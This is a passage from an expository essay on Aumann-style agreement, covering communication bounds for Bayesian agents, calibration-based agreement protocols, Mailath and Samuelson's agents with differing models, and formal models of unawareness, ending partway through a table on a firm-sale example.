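Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, give two other reasons to doubt that the "almost all" result settles the question. One is that real evidence often consists of several continuous measurements. If a doctor measures a patient's temperature and blood pressure and then announces one probability, the announcement will typically not reveal both readings, because many pairs of readings lead to the same probability.

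Their other reason is that a random choice of prior may be the wrong test. The world often produces a state through a series of chance steps, and it may make more sense to vary the probabilities of those steps. The resulting priors can look like rare coincidences even though they come from ordinary situations. In the coin example, the coins could favour heads more or less strongly, and the bag could hold a different mix of them. Ann's first number would still show whether she saw heads but not which flip she saw, because both flips come from the same coin. A prior chosen at random over the states would almost never have this symmetry.

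How much people share also depends on what their messages can express. In an example from Crescenzi, the state is a whole number, and the true state is 4. Ann and Bob each know that it is 3 or 4, and Carol knows that it is a multiple of 4. If they told each other this, they would all know the answer immediately. But each can only say the number if they know it, or 0 if they don't. Given what each would know in other states, Carol works out the answer only after two infinite series of rounds, one after the other.

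### How fast agents agree, and what the speed leaves out

Aaronson showed that if the agents take turns announcing their expectations, at most 1/(δε²) messages bring them within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 64 messages are enough for them to agree within 1/4 with probability at least 3/4.

The proof uses the average square of the agents' estimates, taken over the prior. When Ann announces her estimate, Ben updates his to account for everything he can infer from hers. The average square of his new estimate then exceeds that of hers by the average squared difference between the two. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1, and the process ends within 1/(δε²) messages.

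The messages can also be very short. Ann and Ben can say only whether their estimates are "high", "low" or "medium" compared with those of an imaginary listener who hears the whole conversation but has no private information. They still need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson also constructed cases in which announcing full estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while two short messages with deliberate noise added would be enough.

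These bounds concern only how close the agents' estimates are to each other. Aaronson explicitly sets aside whether the estimates match reality. In the dice example, the agents meet the standard before sending any messages. The probability of success is also calculated from the agents' own prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the result shows only that both agents expected to agree before they talked.

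Aaronson's result on computation has a similar limit, because even a perfect imitation of two ideal Bayesians in the dice example would end at 1/6. He requires agents with limited computing power to imitate ideal Bayesians well enough that a referee with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell the difference. Without this requirement, the agents could agree at once by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/2. The agents can evaluate the quantity at any state and draw random states from either agent's initial cells. They also add noise to their messages, because otherwise a tiny error in an estimate could change which message they send. The number of steps they need does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when the tolerances δ and ε are both 1/10. Aaronson accepts that the procedure is not practical.

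### When agreement does imply accuracy

In the dice example, each person's observation is worthless until it is combined with the other's, which makes it decisive. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, study the opposite case, in which the signals are *substitutes*, meaning that each person's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's.

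The *rectangle substitutes* condition applies to any stage that a conversation might reach. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's signal lies in some set S and Ben's in some set T. For every choice of S and T, learning Ann's exact signal must reduce expected squared error at least as much for someone who knows only this as for someone who also knows Ben's exact signal. The dice fail the test because learning Ann's roll removes none of the error for someone who doesn't know Ben's, but all 5/36 of it for someone who does.

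Frongillo and colleagues say that two agents ε-agree if a quarter of the average squared difference between their estimates is at most ε. They prove that if the signals are rectangle substitutes, two agents who ε-agree have estimates whose average squared distance from the pooled belief is at most 10ε^(1/3), however they reached agreement. If the signals satisfy the condition only approximately, with an error of δ, the bound becomes 10ε^(1/3) + δ.

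The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If Ann and Ben nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so Ben can usually tell which interval Ann's is in. Her estimate barely varies within that interval, so learning her exact signal would barely improve the estimate of an outsider who knew only the interval. The substitutes condition implies that it would improve Ben's estimate no more than the outsider's.

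The guarantee is weak unless the agreement is very close. To guarantee an average squared error of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1), ε has to be one in a billion, which means the two estimates can typically differ by only about 0.00006. But under the theorem's condition, agents who nearly agree will also stay fairly close. Without that condition, they can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply after one more message.

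### Predictors that see different features

All of these results assume that the agents know a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a condition on the agents' track records. In its setting, a doctor and a diagnostic model assess a new case each day. The model was trained on data from many patients, while the doctor can observe things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns stating predictions until the predictions are close enough, and then they learn the true outcome.

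A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the event happens on 70% of the days when they predict 70%. Collina and colleagues require *conversation calibration*, which means the forecasts are also calibrated when the days are grouped by what the other party just said. On the days when the model said 60% and the doctor replied 70% in a given round, the patient should have the disease 70% of the time. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition, but an algorithm with no prior can also meet it.

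If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then over enough days they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days. This is the same bound as Aaronson's. On those days, their final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions. But the result doesn't guarantee that they have pooled what they know. For example, two people who said 1/6 about the dice every day would be perfectly calibrated and always agree.

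*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee about accuracy. It compares the final predictions with the best predictor in some chosen class that can use both parties' features. Each party also has a class of predictors that use only that party's features. The guarantee depends on a *weak learning condition* that relates the three classes. For every probability distribution over features and outcomes, if some joint predictor has a lower expected squared error than the best constant prediction, then some predictor in at least one party's class must too. That predictor need only do slightly better than the constant, even if the joint predictor does much better.

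The parties also have to meet a stronger version of conversation calibration. For any pair of values, on the days when one party predicted the first and the other replied with the second, no predictor in the replying party's own class can have a lower squared error than the replies. If both conditions hold, the average squared error of the final predictions approaches that of the best joint predictor as the number of days grows. The maximum length of each conversation also has to grow, but more slowly than the number of days.

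The main step in the proof concerns the days when the parties settled on a given probability, such as 30%. If some joint predictor would have done better on those days than any constant, then by the weak learning condition, one party could have done so using only their own features. The calibration condition rules this out, so no such joint predictor exists.

Linear predictors, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, satisfy the weak learning condition as long as the weights are bounded. Collina and colleagues also use this to show that once two ideal Bayesians with a correct common prior agree, they are at least as accurate as the best bounded linear predictor given everything either of them has seen. This holds for every prior, including the one in the fair dice example, because the best linear predictor is a much lower standard than the pooled belief. Neither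 die's number changes the probability of a match by itself, so the best linear predictor also gives 1/6 every time.

The weak learning condition is strictly weaker than rectangle substitutes, but this approach still requires it. For any three classes that violate it, there are outcomes for which the predictions pass the calibration test and a joint predictor still does better. The parties also need to exchange more than their opening predictions. In one example, the best predictor is linear for each party alone and for both together, yet no combination of their two opening predictions does as well as the joint predictor. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) applies the same kind of standard to networks of agents that pass on predictions, comparing their predictions with those of the best linear predictor with access to every feature.

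### Sharing probabilities or only decisions

People often tell each other what they would do without saying how sure they are. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe a case in which this loses almost everything. Three random bits are each +1 or −1. Ann sees the first and third, and Ben sees the second. The probability of the event is

1/2 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

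Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Ann can't predict the terms that depend on Ben's bit, so she starts at 0.70. Ben infers that her first bit is +1 and replies with 0.55. Ann learns his bit from this reply and ends at 0.45, the pooled belief. Now suppose they can say only whether the event is more likely than not. Ann says yes and Ben says yes. He would have said yes whatever his bit was, so Ann learns nothing and says yes again. They have agreed on the wrong answer, as they do for a quarter of the possible combinations of bits. Shi and colleagues prove that in longer chains of this kind, agents who exchange probabilities eventually pool all their information, while agents who exchange decisions never convey more than the first bit, provided the first weight is larger than the second.

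The researchers also tested the idea with language models that each saw part of a maze and had to choose moves together. When the models stated probabilities, they often did no better than when they stated only their preferred moves. Correcting the probabilities for systematic bias improved their results.

Agreement on a decision can also be weak evidence that the decision is good. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) considers two agents who share a goal but have different observations. If c is the smallest number of bits that would let them make the best decision, they can agree immediately on an action whose expected value is only 2^(−c/2) on a scale where the maximum is 1, or about 0.03 when c is ten. Agents who keep communicating until their agreed action would never change are guaranteed at least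 that value, but this can take a number of steps proportional to the number of possible observations, which is far slower than having one agent state what it observed.

Bedaywi and colleagues also show that if either rectangle substitutes or the weak learning condition holds, a short conversation designed for the purpose could achieve nearly the same result. The number of bits it needs doesn't grow with the number of possible observations. So under the known conditions where agreement leads to good decisions, the agents needed to tell each other very little.

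### Is everyday testimony already Aumann agreement?

Some writers on the theorem argue that it describes most of ordinary life. A traveller asks a station clerk when the next train leaves, hears "9:40", and believes it. Before asking, the traveller gave 9:40 a low probability and the clerk gave it a high one, so by Aumann's definition they disagreed. They then agree, although the traveller has not seen the timetable. On this view, people overlook such disagreements because they end quickly, and notice only those that last, often between people who don't trust each other.

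The usual reply is that this is one-way communication. The traveller adopts the clerk's belief, but the clerk learns nothing and may not know whether the traveller was convinced. If the clerk doesn't know, their beliefs are not common knowledge and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also isn't needed to explain the agreement, since anyone should adopt the opinion of an honest person who has seen all their evidence and more. A child who trusts a parent out of habit would end up agreeing too, so agreement alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned as the theorem describes.

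The lack of exact common knowledge is the weaker part of this reply. A fact is *common p-belief* when everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes a result by Monderer and Samet, later refined by Neeman, that if two agents share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. If p is 95%, that is five percentage points. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* gives a similar bound for agents who have only approximate common knowledge of the ranges their posteriors lie in. If the traveller repeats "9:40?" and the clerk nods, they may come close enough to common knowledge for such results to apply.

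The more important difference is that the exchange is one-way. If the clerk knows everything relevant that the traveller knows, the clerk's belief is already the pooled belief, and the traveller only has to copy it. Such testimony is the easiest case of pooling, so its success is no evidence that people can combine information when each has a different part of it. In that case, they usually describe what they have seen. Two people playing with real dice would just say what they had rolled, which works because both know what "a 4" means.

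## What happens when agents use different variables to think about the same event?

Telling people what you have seen helps only if they think it bears on the question. Suppose a seed germinates only in soil that is both warm and wet. Ann has noticed that warmth matters, but she thinks moisture is irrelevant. If Ben tells her that the soil is wet, she understands him but sees no reason to change her estimate of whether the seed will germinate.

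Mailath and Samuelson developed a theory of agents like Ann. They start from a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage that nobody can reason about a complete description of the universe, so people work with "modest little worlds" suited to the problem at hand. In their theory, a state lists the values of many variables. An agent's *model* is the set of variables that the agent treats as relevant to the event A, and the agent's *theory* gives the event a probability for each combination of their values:

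Theory at m = P(A given that the model's variables have the values m)

These probabilities are correct. Mailath and Samuelson imagine that each agent has an unlimited record of past cases and counts how often the event occurred for each combination. Suppose half of all plots are warm and, independently, half are wet. Ann's record shows that seeds never germinate in cold plots and germinate in half of the warm ones. She attributes the difference between warm plots to chance.

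An agent who gets new information uses it only to work out the values of the variables in her model. She then averages her theory over the values that are still possible:

Belief = sum over m of P(m given the information) × theory at m

When Ann hears that the soil is wet, she still thinks it has a 1/2 probability of being warm, because wet plots are no more likely to be warm than dry ones. Her belief therefore stays at 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Someone whose model contained both variables would move to 1/2 on hearing that the soil was wet and to 0 on hearing that it was dry, but Ann stays at 1/4 in both cases. The numbers come from Mailath and Samuelson's first example, which does not involve seeds.

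Ann would respond to moisture if it were evidence of warmth. Suppose 80% of wet plots are warm and 80% of warm plots are wet. She would then start at 0.4 and move to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when she heard that the soil was wet. The correct figure would be 0.8, so she would move in the right direction but not far enough.

In the rest of their analysis, Mailath and Samuelson assume that agents observe only the variables in their own models, since people tend not to process information they consider irrelevant. An agent's first belief is then the same as it would be with a complete model, and differences appear only when agents start to learn from each other.

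### Learning from someone with a larger model

Their second example has four variables, which we can think of as signs that a share price will rise. The first two concern the company's sales and debts, and the other two come from a chart of past prices. The price rises if at least two of the four signs are good. Each sign is good half the time. The two company signs match three times out of four, as do the two chart signs, but the company signs are independent of the chart signs.

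Ann uses all four signs. Ben uses only the chart, so his theory depends on how many of the chart signs are good.

| Good chart signs | Ben's probability of a rise |
|---|---|
| Two | 1 |
| One | 5/8 |
| None | 3/8 |

If one chart sign is good, the price rises when at least one company sign is good, which happens 5/8 of the time. If neither chart sign is good, the price rises only when both company signs are good, which happens 3/8 of the time. Ben doesn't know about this mechanism, but he gets the right frequencies from his record.

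Ann has seen the company's debts and the first chart sign. Ben has seen the second chart sign. They announce their beliefs at the same time, update, and announce again. Suppose both of Ann's signs are good and Ben's is bad. Ann announces 1, because two good signs are enough to make her certain. Ben announces 7/16. Ann would have said 1 only if the first chart sign was good, so Ben now knows that one chart sign is good and the other is bad. He moves to 5/8 and stays there. Ann's certainty also implies that the debts are good, but Ben's model doesn't include debts. If it had included all four signs, the same announcement would have moved him to 1.

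Ben can move in the opposite direction to Ann. Suppose the first chart sign is Ann's only good one, and Ben's sign is bad again. Ann starts at 13/16, which she would also have said if only the debts were good. From Ben's 7/16, she learns that his sign is bad, so the price can rise only if sales are good. Since the debts are bad, she gives good sales a probability of 1/4. She would have said 3/4 if the debts had been her good sign, so Ben infers from her drop to 1/4 that the first chart sign is good, and he rises to 5/8.

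Ann and Ben cannot end up certain of opposite things. In this theory, an agent who reaches a probability of 0 or 1 is always right, because a theory gives a probability of 1 only to combinations for which the event has always occurred.

Mailath and Samuelson offer two interpretations of how Ben learns from Ann, and he ends up with the same belief under both. In the first, which they prefer and call *unknown sense*, he has no idea how she arrives at her numbers, but his record includes past announcements and shows that the first chart sign was good whenever she said 1. In the second, *known nonsense*, Ben understands Ann's model but thinks she is wrong to care about sales and debts. An investor might likewise understand how an astrologer predicts share prices without adding the zodiac to her own model.

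*The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows that if the agents know each other's models, their final beliefs are common knowledge. Ann and Ben then have a common prior and common knowledge that one of them assigns the event probability 1 and the other 5/8. Aumann's proof fails here because it requires both posteriors to be averages of the same quantity over M, the cell of the meet, whereas each agent's posterior is the average of their own theory over M. If their models were the same, they would be averaging the same theory and Aumann's result would apply.

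### Why this differs from having different priors

An economist could explain the same disagreement by giving Ann and Ben different priors. Mailath and Samuelson see different priors as a symptom of different models, and argue that working with models directly puts tighter limits on what people can believe.

In this theory, agents who have no information all give the event the same probability, whatever their models contain. Agents also agree if they all have the same information and it concerns only variables in everyone's model. For example, if Ben's model includes both warmth and moisture, and he and Ann learn only that a plot is warm, both give the event probability 1/2. Lasting disagreement can arise only when some of the information concerns variables that at least one agent ignores.

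Different priors impose almost no such limits. *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd* considers agents who use every variable and all see the same growing body of information. Given a suitable prior, each agent could hold almost any finite sequence of beliefs. The main restriction is that a belief can rise after one piece of news only if it could have fallen after another. An economist who can choose people's priors freely can therefore explain nearly any disagreement, so the explanation predicts very little.

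### When agents disagree, and when all of them are wrong

Suppose Ann considers only warmth and has measured it, while Ben considers both warmth and moisture and has measured moisture. On a warm, wet plot, both begin with a probability of 1/2. Ann would have said 0 if the plot were cold, so Ben learns that it is warm and moves to 1. Ann stays at 1/2, so they end up disagreeing. On a cold plot, both end at 0 and agree.

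Mailath and Samuelson prove a general version of this for two agents and independent variables. Suppose one agent has seen a variable that affects her belief but is missing from the other's model. The two can then agree in every state only if their announcements do not reveal all the relevant information. If they did, her belief would vary with that variable and his would not, so they would disagree for at least one of its values.

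The condition about hidden information is needed. Suppose the event is that exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Ann's model includes both coins, and she has seen the first. Ben's model includes only the second coin, which he has seen. Both give the event probability 1/2 whatever they saw, so they always agree, for the same reason as the dice players in the previous section. Agents can also agree when their variables are correlated, because one variable can then substitute for another.

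Mailath and Samuelson show that a group whose members disagree can also be wrong on average, contrary to the usual argument for the "wisdom of the crowd". In one of their examples, recast here as a medical case, patients do badly unless they take both of two medicines or neither. Half of the patients take each medicine, independently of the other. Ann's model contains only the first medicine and Ben's only the second. Each knows whether the patient took the medicine in their own model.

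| Medicines taken | Correct probability of recovery | Ann's belief | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7/8 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| Only the first | 1/4 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| Only the second | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 7/8 | 9/16 | 1/2 |

Ann and Ben learn nothing from each other, because knowing whether the patient took one medicine doesn't help predict whether they took the other. Together they know everything about the case, but the correct probability is always outside the range between their two estimates, so no average of them could be correct. Someone who knew how the medicines interact could use the two announced estimates to work out what the patient took and give the correct probability, but neither Ann nor Ben can.

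This happens in at least some states whenever the following conditions hold. There are finitely many variables, and every combination of their values is possible. The agents' models share no variables, and together they contain exactly the variables needed to determine whether the event occurs. Each of these variables has been seen by at least one agent, and no agent's model contains all of them.

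The pooled belief, calculated with a complete model, is then always 0 or 1. Suppose that in every state at least one agent were also certain. If Ann is certain of the event for some values of her variables, then it occurs whatever the values of Ben's, so Ben can never be certain that it won't occur. All the certain agents would therefore agree, and the event would either always occur or never occur. But then no variables would be needed to determine whether it occurs. So in some state every agent is uncertain, and the correct belief of 0 or 1 lies outside the range of their beliefs.

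Giving one agent more information can also make another's conclusions worse. In a version of an example by Mailath and Samuelson, a staircase lamp can light only when its two switches are in opposite positions. It then lights 80% of the time with a new bulb and 40% of the time with an old one. When the second switch is down, the bulb is equally likely to be new or old, but when that switch is up, the bulb is twice as likely to be new as old. The first switch is up half the time, independently of the second switch and the bulb. Ann considers both switches and the bulb's age, and has seen the first switch. Ben ignores the first switch and has seen only the second.

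Ben says 30% if his switch is down and 33% if it is up, so Ann learns its position. In half of all cases, she can then conclude that the lamp is off. If Ben also sees the bulb, he says 40% for a new bulb and 20% for an old one, whatever the position of his switch. Ann then learns about the bulb but not the switch, and she never arrives at the correct probability.

### How much must the models have in common?

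Agents can come close to agreement without having identical models. Mailath and Samuelson prove that if two agents' theories are sufficiently correlated, their final beliefs will probably be close, whatever information each has. In *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, they imagine an economist who predicts an election from employment and inflation, and a political scientist who predicts it from voters' sense that the country is on the right track. Their models may have no variables in common, but if the economy and the public mood move together, the two forecasters will reach similar views. If the correlation is perfect, their models are the same except for the variables used to express them.

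A second result is that if agents' models grow, and every variable that enters one agent's model eventually enters everyone's, their final beliefs become close. An event may depend on infinitely many variables, but only a limited number can matter much, so once every model includes those, the remaining differences have little effect. The variables they share can even be a negligible fraction of each model. For example, Ann might consider the first thousand variables and all the odd-numbered ones, while Ben considers the first thousand and all the even-numbered ones.

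The third result concerns large groups in which each agent's model is chosen at random and each agent sees only a few variables. It assumes that announcements don't hide relevant information the way the coin-matching announcements did. In a large enough group, the average final belief is then very likely to be close to the truth, with an error not much larger than the proportion of agents whose models lack the important variables. Agents with good models improve the average only because there are enough of them, not because they convert the others. The information can be scattered widely, but many agents must know how to interpret it.

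Mailath and Samuelson began this work with a puzzle about prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and observers read the price as the event's probability. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey had proved that Bayesian traders with a common prior and a common model should not trade in these markets. People do trade, so at least one of these assumptions must be false. Traders with different models can trade, but those differences generally prevent them from combining their information perfectly.

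Such markets should therefore work best when traders have different information but similar ideas about what matters. Mailath and Samuelson apply this to Francis Galton's report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The median of nearly 800 guesses was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true 1,198. The competitors probably had similar ideas about what makes an ox heavy, even though their impressions of this one differed. This is a plausible explanation for the accuracy of the median, but Galton's figures don't test it, and the theory uses announced beliefs in place of market prices.

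### Disagreement after unlimited data

Mailath and Samuelson's agents know exactly what the variables in their models imply about the event, but the people in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) are slightly unsure how to interpret what they see. Earlier results showed that people who know how likely each signal is under each hypothesis will eventually agree if they see infinitely many signals. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about those probabilities can leave people with substantially different beliefs.

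A made-up example shows how this can happen. A machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and a test on it gives high or low readings. Ann is 99% sure that a faulty machine gives high readings 60% of the time and a sound one 40%. Ben is 99% sure that the figures are 61% and 39%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all whole percentages from 1 to 100, whether the machine is faulty or sound. They watch the same endless series of readings, and exactly 60% are high.

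Ann is now almost certain that the machine is faulty. Ben thought a figure of 60% was very unlikely, and equally so, for both kinds of machine, so he stays at 1/2. More data can't help, because both already know the long-run figure exactly. Reducing their uncertainty from 1% to one in a million wouldn't help either, because Ben's two small probabilities would shrink together, leaving their ratio the same.

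The outcome depends on how people distribute this small remaining probability. If Ben had thought a figure of 60% was ten times as likely with a faulty machine as with a sound one, he would have ended at about 91%. Acemoglu and colleagues describe when a little uncertainty leads to significant lasting disagreement.

Ann and Ben use the same variables here and have seen the same readings. Mailath and Samuelson assume that everyone's theory is correct, so in their theory Ann and Ben would have to agree. Sharing variables therefore doesn't guarantee agreement if people interpret them even slightly differently.

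### Inflation forecasters who could see each other's forecasts

Mailath and Samuelson cite a study of professional forecasters as evidence that people reason the way they describe. *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates* (Giacomini, Skreta and Turén, 2018) followed about 75 forecasters, most of them at banks and other financial institutions, who predicted annual US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014. Forecasts for most of those years began 18 months before the year ended. Forecasters could revise at any time on their Bloomberg terminals, which also showed the average forecast and everyone else's latest figure, labelled with the institution's name.

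In a typical month, only 40% to 50% of the forecasters changed their forecast. Those who did were more accurate as a group than those who didn't. Inattention therefore explains some of the disagreement, but forecasters who updated in the same month also disagreed. Differences remained near the end of the year, when most of the monthly inflation figures were already public.

Giacomini and colleagues found that a simple theory fits the normal years well. In this theory, each forecaster starts with a different figure and is fairly confident in it. Those who update use Bayes' rule, and all give new public data the same weight. Suppose two forecasters start at 2% and 3%, and each gives a new signal of 2.4% a weight of one-fifth. They move to 2.08% and 2.88%, so the gap between them narrows only from 1 percentage point to 0.8. A version in which forecasters learn from the average forecast fitted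 less well, so the researchers found no support for the idea that forecasters copy each other.

The theory failed for the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. Disagreement among the forecasters rose sharply partway through the forecasting period, and their estimated confidence in their starting figures fell. Giacomini and colleagues suggest that the forecasters discarded their models and stopped following Bayes' rule.

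The study shows that experts can keep disagreeing while they watch each other's forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that they use different variables. The researchers use "model" to mean anything that shifts a forecaster's starting figure, including personal judgement, optimism and career incentives. In the published version, *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates* (2020), they conclude that different priors and inattention are enough to explain the disagreement in normal times. Mailath and Samuelson wanted to replace that explanation. Bloomberg also didn't rank the forecasters by accuracy or pay them for it, so their published figures may not have been exactly what they believed.

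### Why don't the agents change their models?

An agent with an unlimited record of past cases could surely discover that her model leaves something out. Ann could sort her warm plots by moisture and see that seeds germinate in all the wet ones and none of the dry ones. Mailath and Samuelson agree that she seems to be "throwing away useful information", but they say that they assume an unlimited record only to give her a correct theory, and that a two-variable example stands in for a far more complex world.

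Real people have limited data and an endless list of variables they could add. Mailath and Samuelson quote the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz: "How we describe the world is a matter of language, not of fact." Any description can be made finer, and an observation that doesn't fit can always be blamed on some factor nobody measured. Infinitely many models will fit any finite set of data perfectly. People therefore have to choose a model before they can learn anything from data, and those who choose in different ways may keep different models. Letting them switch models wouldn't necessarily lead them to the same one, because they might consider different alternatives or follow different rules for switching.

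This explains why people's models stay incomplete, but it doesn't explain why Ben learns so little from Ann. Every time she says the probability that the share price will rise is 1 and he settles on 5/8, the price rises. Ben would fail the test of conversation calibration that Collina and colleagues use, which compares a person's forecasts with the outcomes that followed the same exchange. He could pass it without knowing anything about sales or debts, just by counting how often the price rose after Ann said 1.

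The same method would work for the two medicines. Each pair of announcements corresponds to one combination of medicines, so Ann and Ben could learn the correct probabilities from a record of how often patients recovered after each pair. Mailath and Samuelson's agents already have a record of past announcements, but they use it only to infer the values of variables in their own models. Treating the other person's number as a separate variable would remove the disagreement in both examples. But this requires many past conversations about similar cases, which two people arguing about a single election don't have.

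## What happens when one agent has never conceived of the possibility under discussion?

In the seed example, Ann knew what moisture was but thought it was irrelevant. Sometimes a person has never thought of a possibility at all. When the economist Oliver Hart was planning a house, he did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) use a case like his to separate unawareness from uncertainty in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*.

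Suppose two people are each about to sign a contract with a builder. The first has wondered whether the city will allow his driveway and thinks approval is 90% likely. He can phone the city to check, or add a clause to the contract in case it refuses. The second has never thought about driveway rules, so neither step occurs to him. He assigns no probability to a ban, which is different from assigning it a probability of zero, because zero would mean he had considered a ban and dismissed it.

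### Why an ordinary state space has no room for unawareness

In Aumann's model, agents always know what they don't know. If Ann's cell isn't wholly inside an event E, she doesn't know E at any state in the cell, because her cell is the same at all of them. The event "Ann doesn't know E" therefore contains her whole cell, so she knows that she doesn't know E. In this model, the second homeowner would know that he didn't know about the driveway rules.

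An obvious remedy is to drop the partition and let agents fail to draw conclusions from what they observe. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog would have barked if a man had broken into a house last night, and the cat would have howled if a strange dog had got in. Both animals were silent, so Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson would have understood a bark or a howl, but he draws no conclusion from silence and still thinks all three states possible (a man came, a strange dog came, or nobody did).

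Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't ruled out the state in which a man came, the dog barked and he knew. This resembles unawareness, but Watson considers a break-in by a man possible, so he has hardly failed to conceive of it. Dekel and colleagues point out that if unawareness means having no knowledge of an event at any level, then Watson is unaware of the man but, oddly, aware of the event that he is unaware of the man.

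To show that the problem is general, they state three conditions on unawareness of an event E:

- *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that they are unaware of E.
- *AU introspection*: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

KU introspection allows people to know that they are unaware of something, as long as they don't know what it is. In *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) borrows an example from Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo in which a doctor refers a patient to a specialist because the specialist will have heard of diseases that the doctor hasn't. But the doctor can't name one of those diseases and say she is unaware of it. AU introspection holds for a similar reason, since anyone who can think about being unaware of driveway rules is already thinking about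 driveway rules.

Now suppose the homeowner is unaware of E, the event that the city forbids his driveway. Write U(E) for the event that he is unaware of E. By AU introspection, he is unaware of U(E) as well. By plausibility, applied to U(E), he doesn't know that he doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection, there is no state in which he knows U(E), so "he doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state. It is therefore the whole state space, Ω. So the homeowner doesn't know Ω, which means that he fails to know something that is true in every state. With K for "knows", the argument is

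U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ not K(not K(U(E))) = not K(Ω).

In Aumann's model, every agent knows Ω, since every cell lies inside it. The last set is therefore empty, so the homeowner can't be unaware of E in any state. The argument doesn't depend on partitions, so it also covers models like Watson's, in which agents reason badly but still know whatever is true in every state.

Dekel and colleagues show that the problem remains even if agents don't know everything that is true in every state. Dropping that assumption is reasonable, since mathematicians work hard to discover theorems that could not have been false. But the paper adds a modest requirement, that anyone who is aware of a claim knows that the claim implies itself. "If the roof leaks, then it leaks" is true in every state, so in this model it is the event Ω. An agent who doesn't know Ω must then be unaware of leaking roofs, and of everything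 else. The homeowner who overlooked a driveway rule would therefore be unaware of everything and know nothing.

The problem comes from combining two assumptions. Every claim is either true or false in each state, and an agent who knows one claim also knows any other claim that is true in exactly the same states. "The roof leaks or it doesn't" and "the city forbids the driveway or it doesn't" are both true in every state, so the homeowner can't know one without knowing the other.

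*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem of Dekel and colleagues doesn't establish that ordinary state spaces cannot represent unawareness. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and concludes that only one of them may be impossible to represent in such models. Dekel and colleagues had a narrow notion in mind, in which a doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS because she didn't foresee that such a disease could exist. Someone who has heard the name but can't say what it refers to isn't unaware in this sense, because they know that there is something they don't know.

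### A list of what each agent can think about

The two main repairs each give up one of these assumptions. Schipper's version of a story about the sale of a firm shows how they work. Ann owns a firm whose shares are worth $100 each, and she knows that a possible lawsuit would lower that value by $20. Ben, who may buy the firm, has never thought of the lawsuit, but he has thought of an innovation that would raise the value by $20, which Ann has never thought of. Neither knows whether the change they have in mind will happen, and each knows that the other hasn't thought of it.

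In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1988) kept the ordinary state space and gave each agent, in each state, a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. An agent *implicitly knows* a sentence if it is true in every state the agent considers possible, and *explicitly knows* it if it is also on the agent's list.

The firm example has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. Ann's list contains only sentences about the lawsuit, and Ben's only sentences about the innovation. "The lawsuit happens or it doesn't" is true in all four states, so both implicitly know it, but only Ann explicitly knows it. Two sentences can now be true in the same states while an agent explicitly knows only one of them, so the impossibility argument no longer applies.

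The lists can contain anything. An agent could be aware of "A and B" but not of "B and A", which might describe someone who reads only the top of a page of search results. Most work on unawareness, however, requires that agents be aware of a compound sentence exactly when they are aware of each of its basic parts, and that they know what is on their own lists.

Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to make sense of when unawareness means lacking a concept, because Isaac Newton could then implicitly know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. He also notes that the model describes the agents only from the outside. If Ben saw the diagram of the four states, he would learn about the lawsuit.

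### Richer and poorer state spaces

In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004 draft, published 2006), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper replaced the single state space with a collection of spaces, each of which can express some possibilities and not others. A *projection* maps each state of a richer space to a state of a poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer space can't express, so "lawsuit and innovation" becomes "lawsuit" in a space that can't express the innovation. The spaces form a *lattice*, which means that for any group of them there is a least rich space that can express everything any of them can, and a richest space that can express only what all of them can.

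Modeling the firm requires four state spaces. The table shows the value of a share in each state, and the average value in each space if all its states are equally likely.

| What the space can express | Share values | Average | Who reasons in it |
|---|---|---|---|
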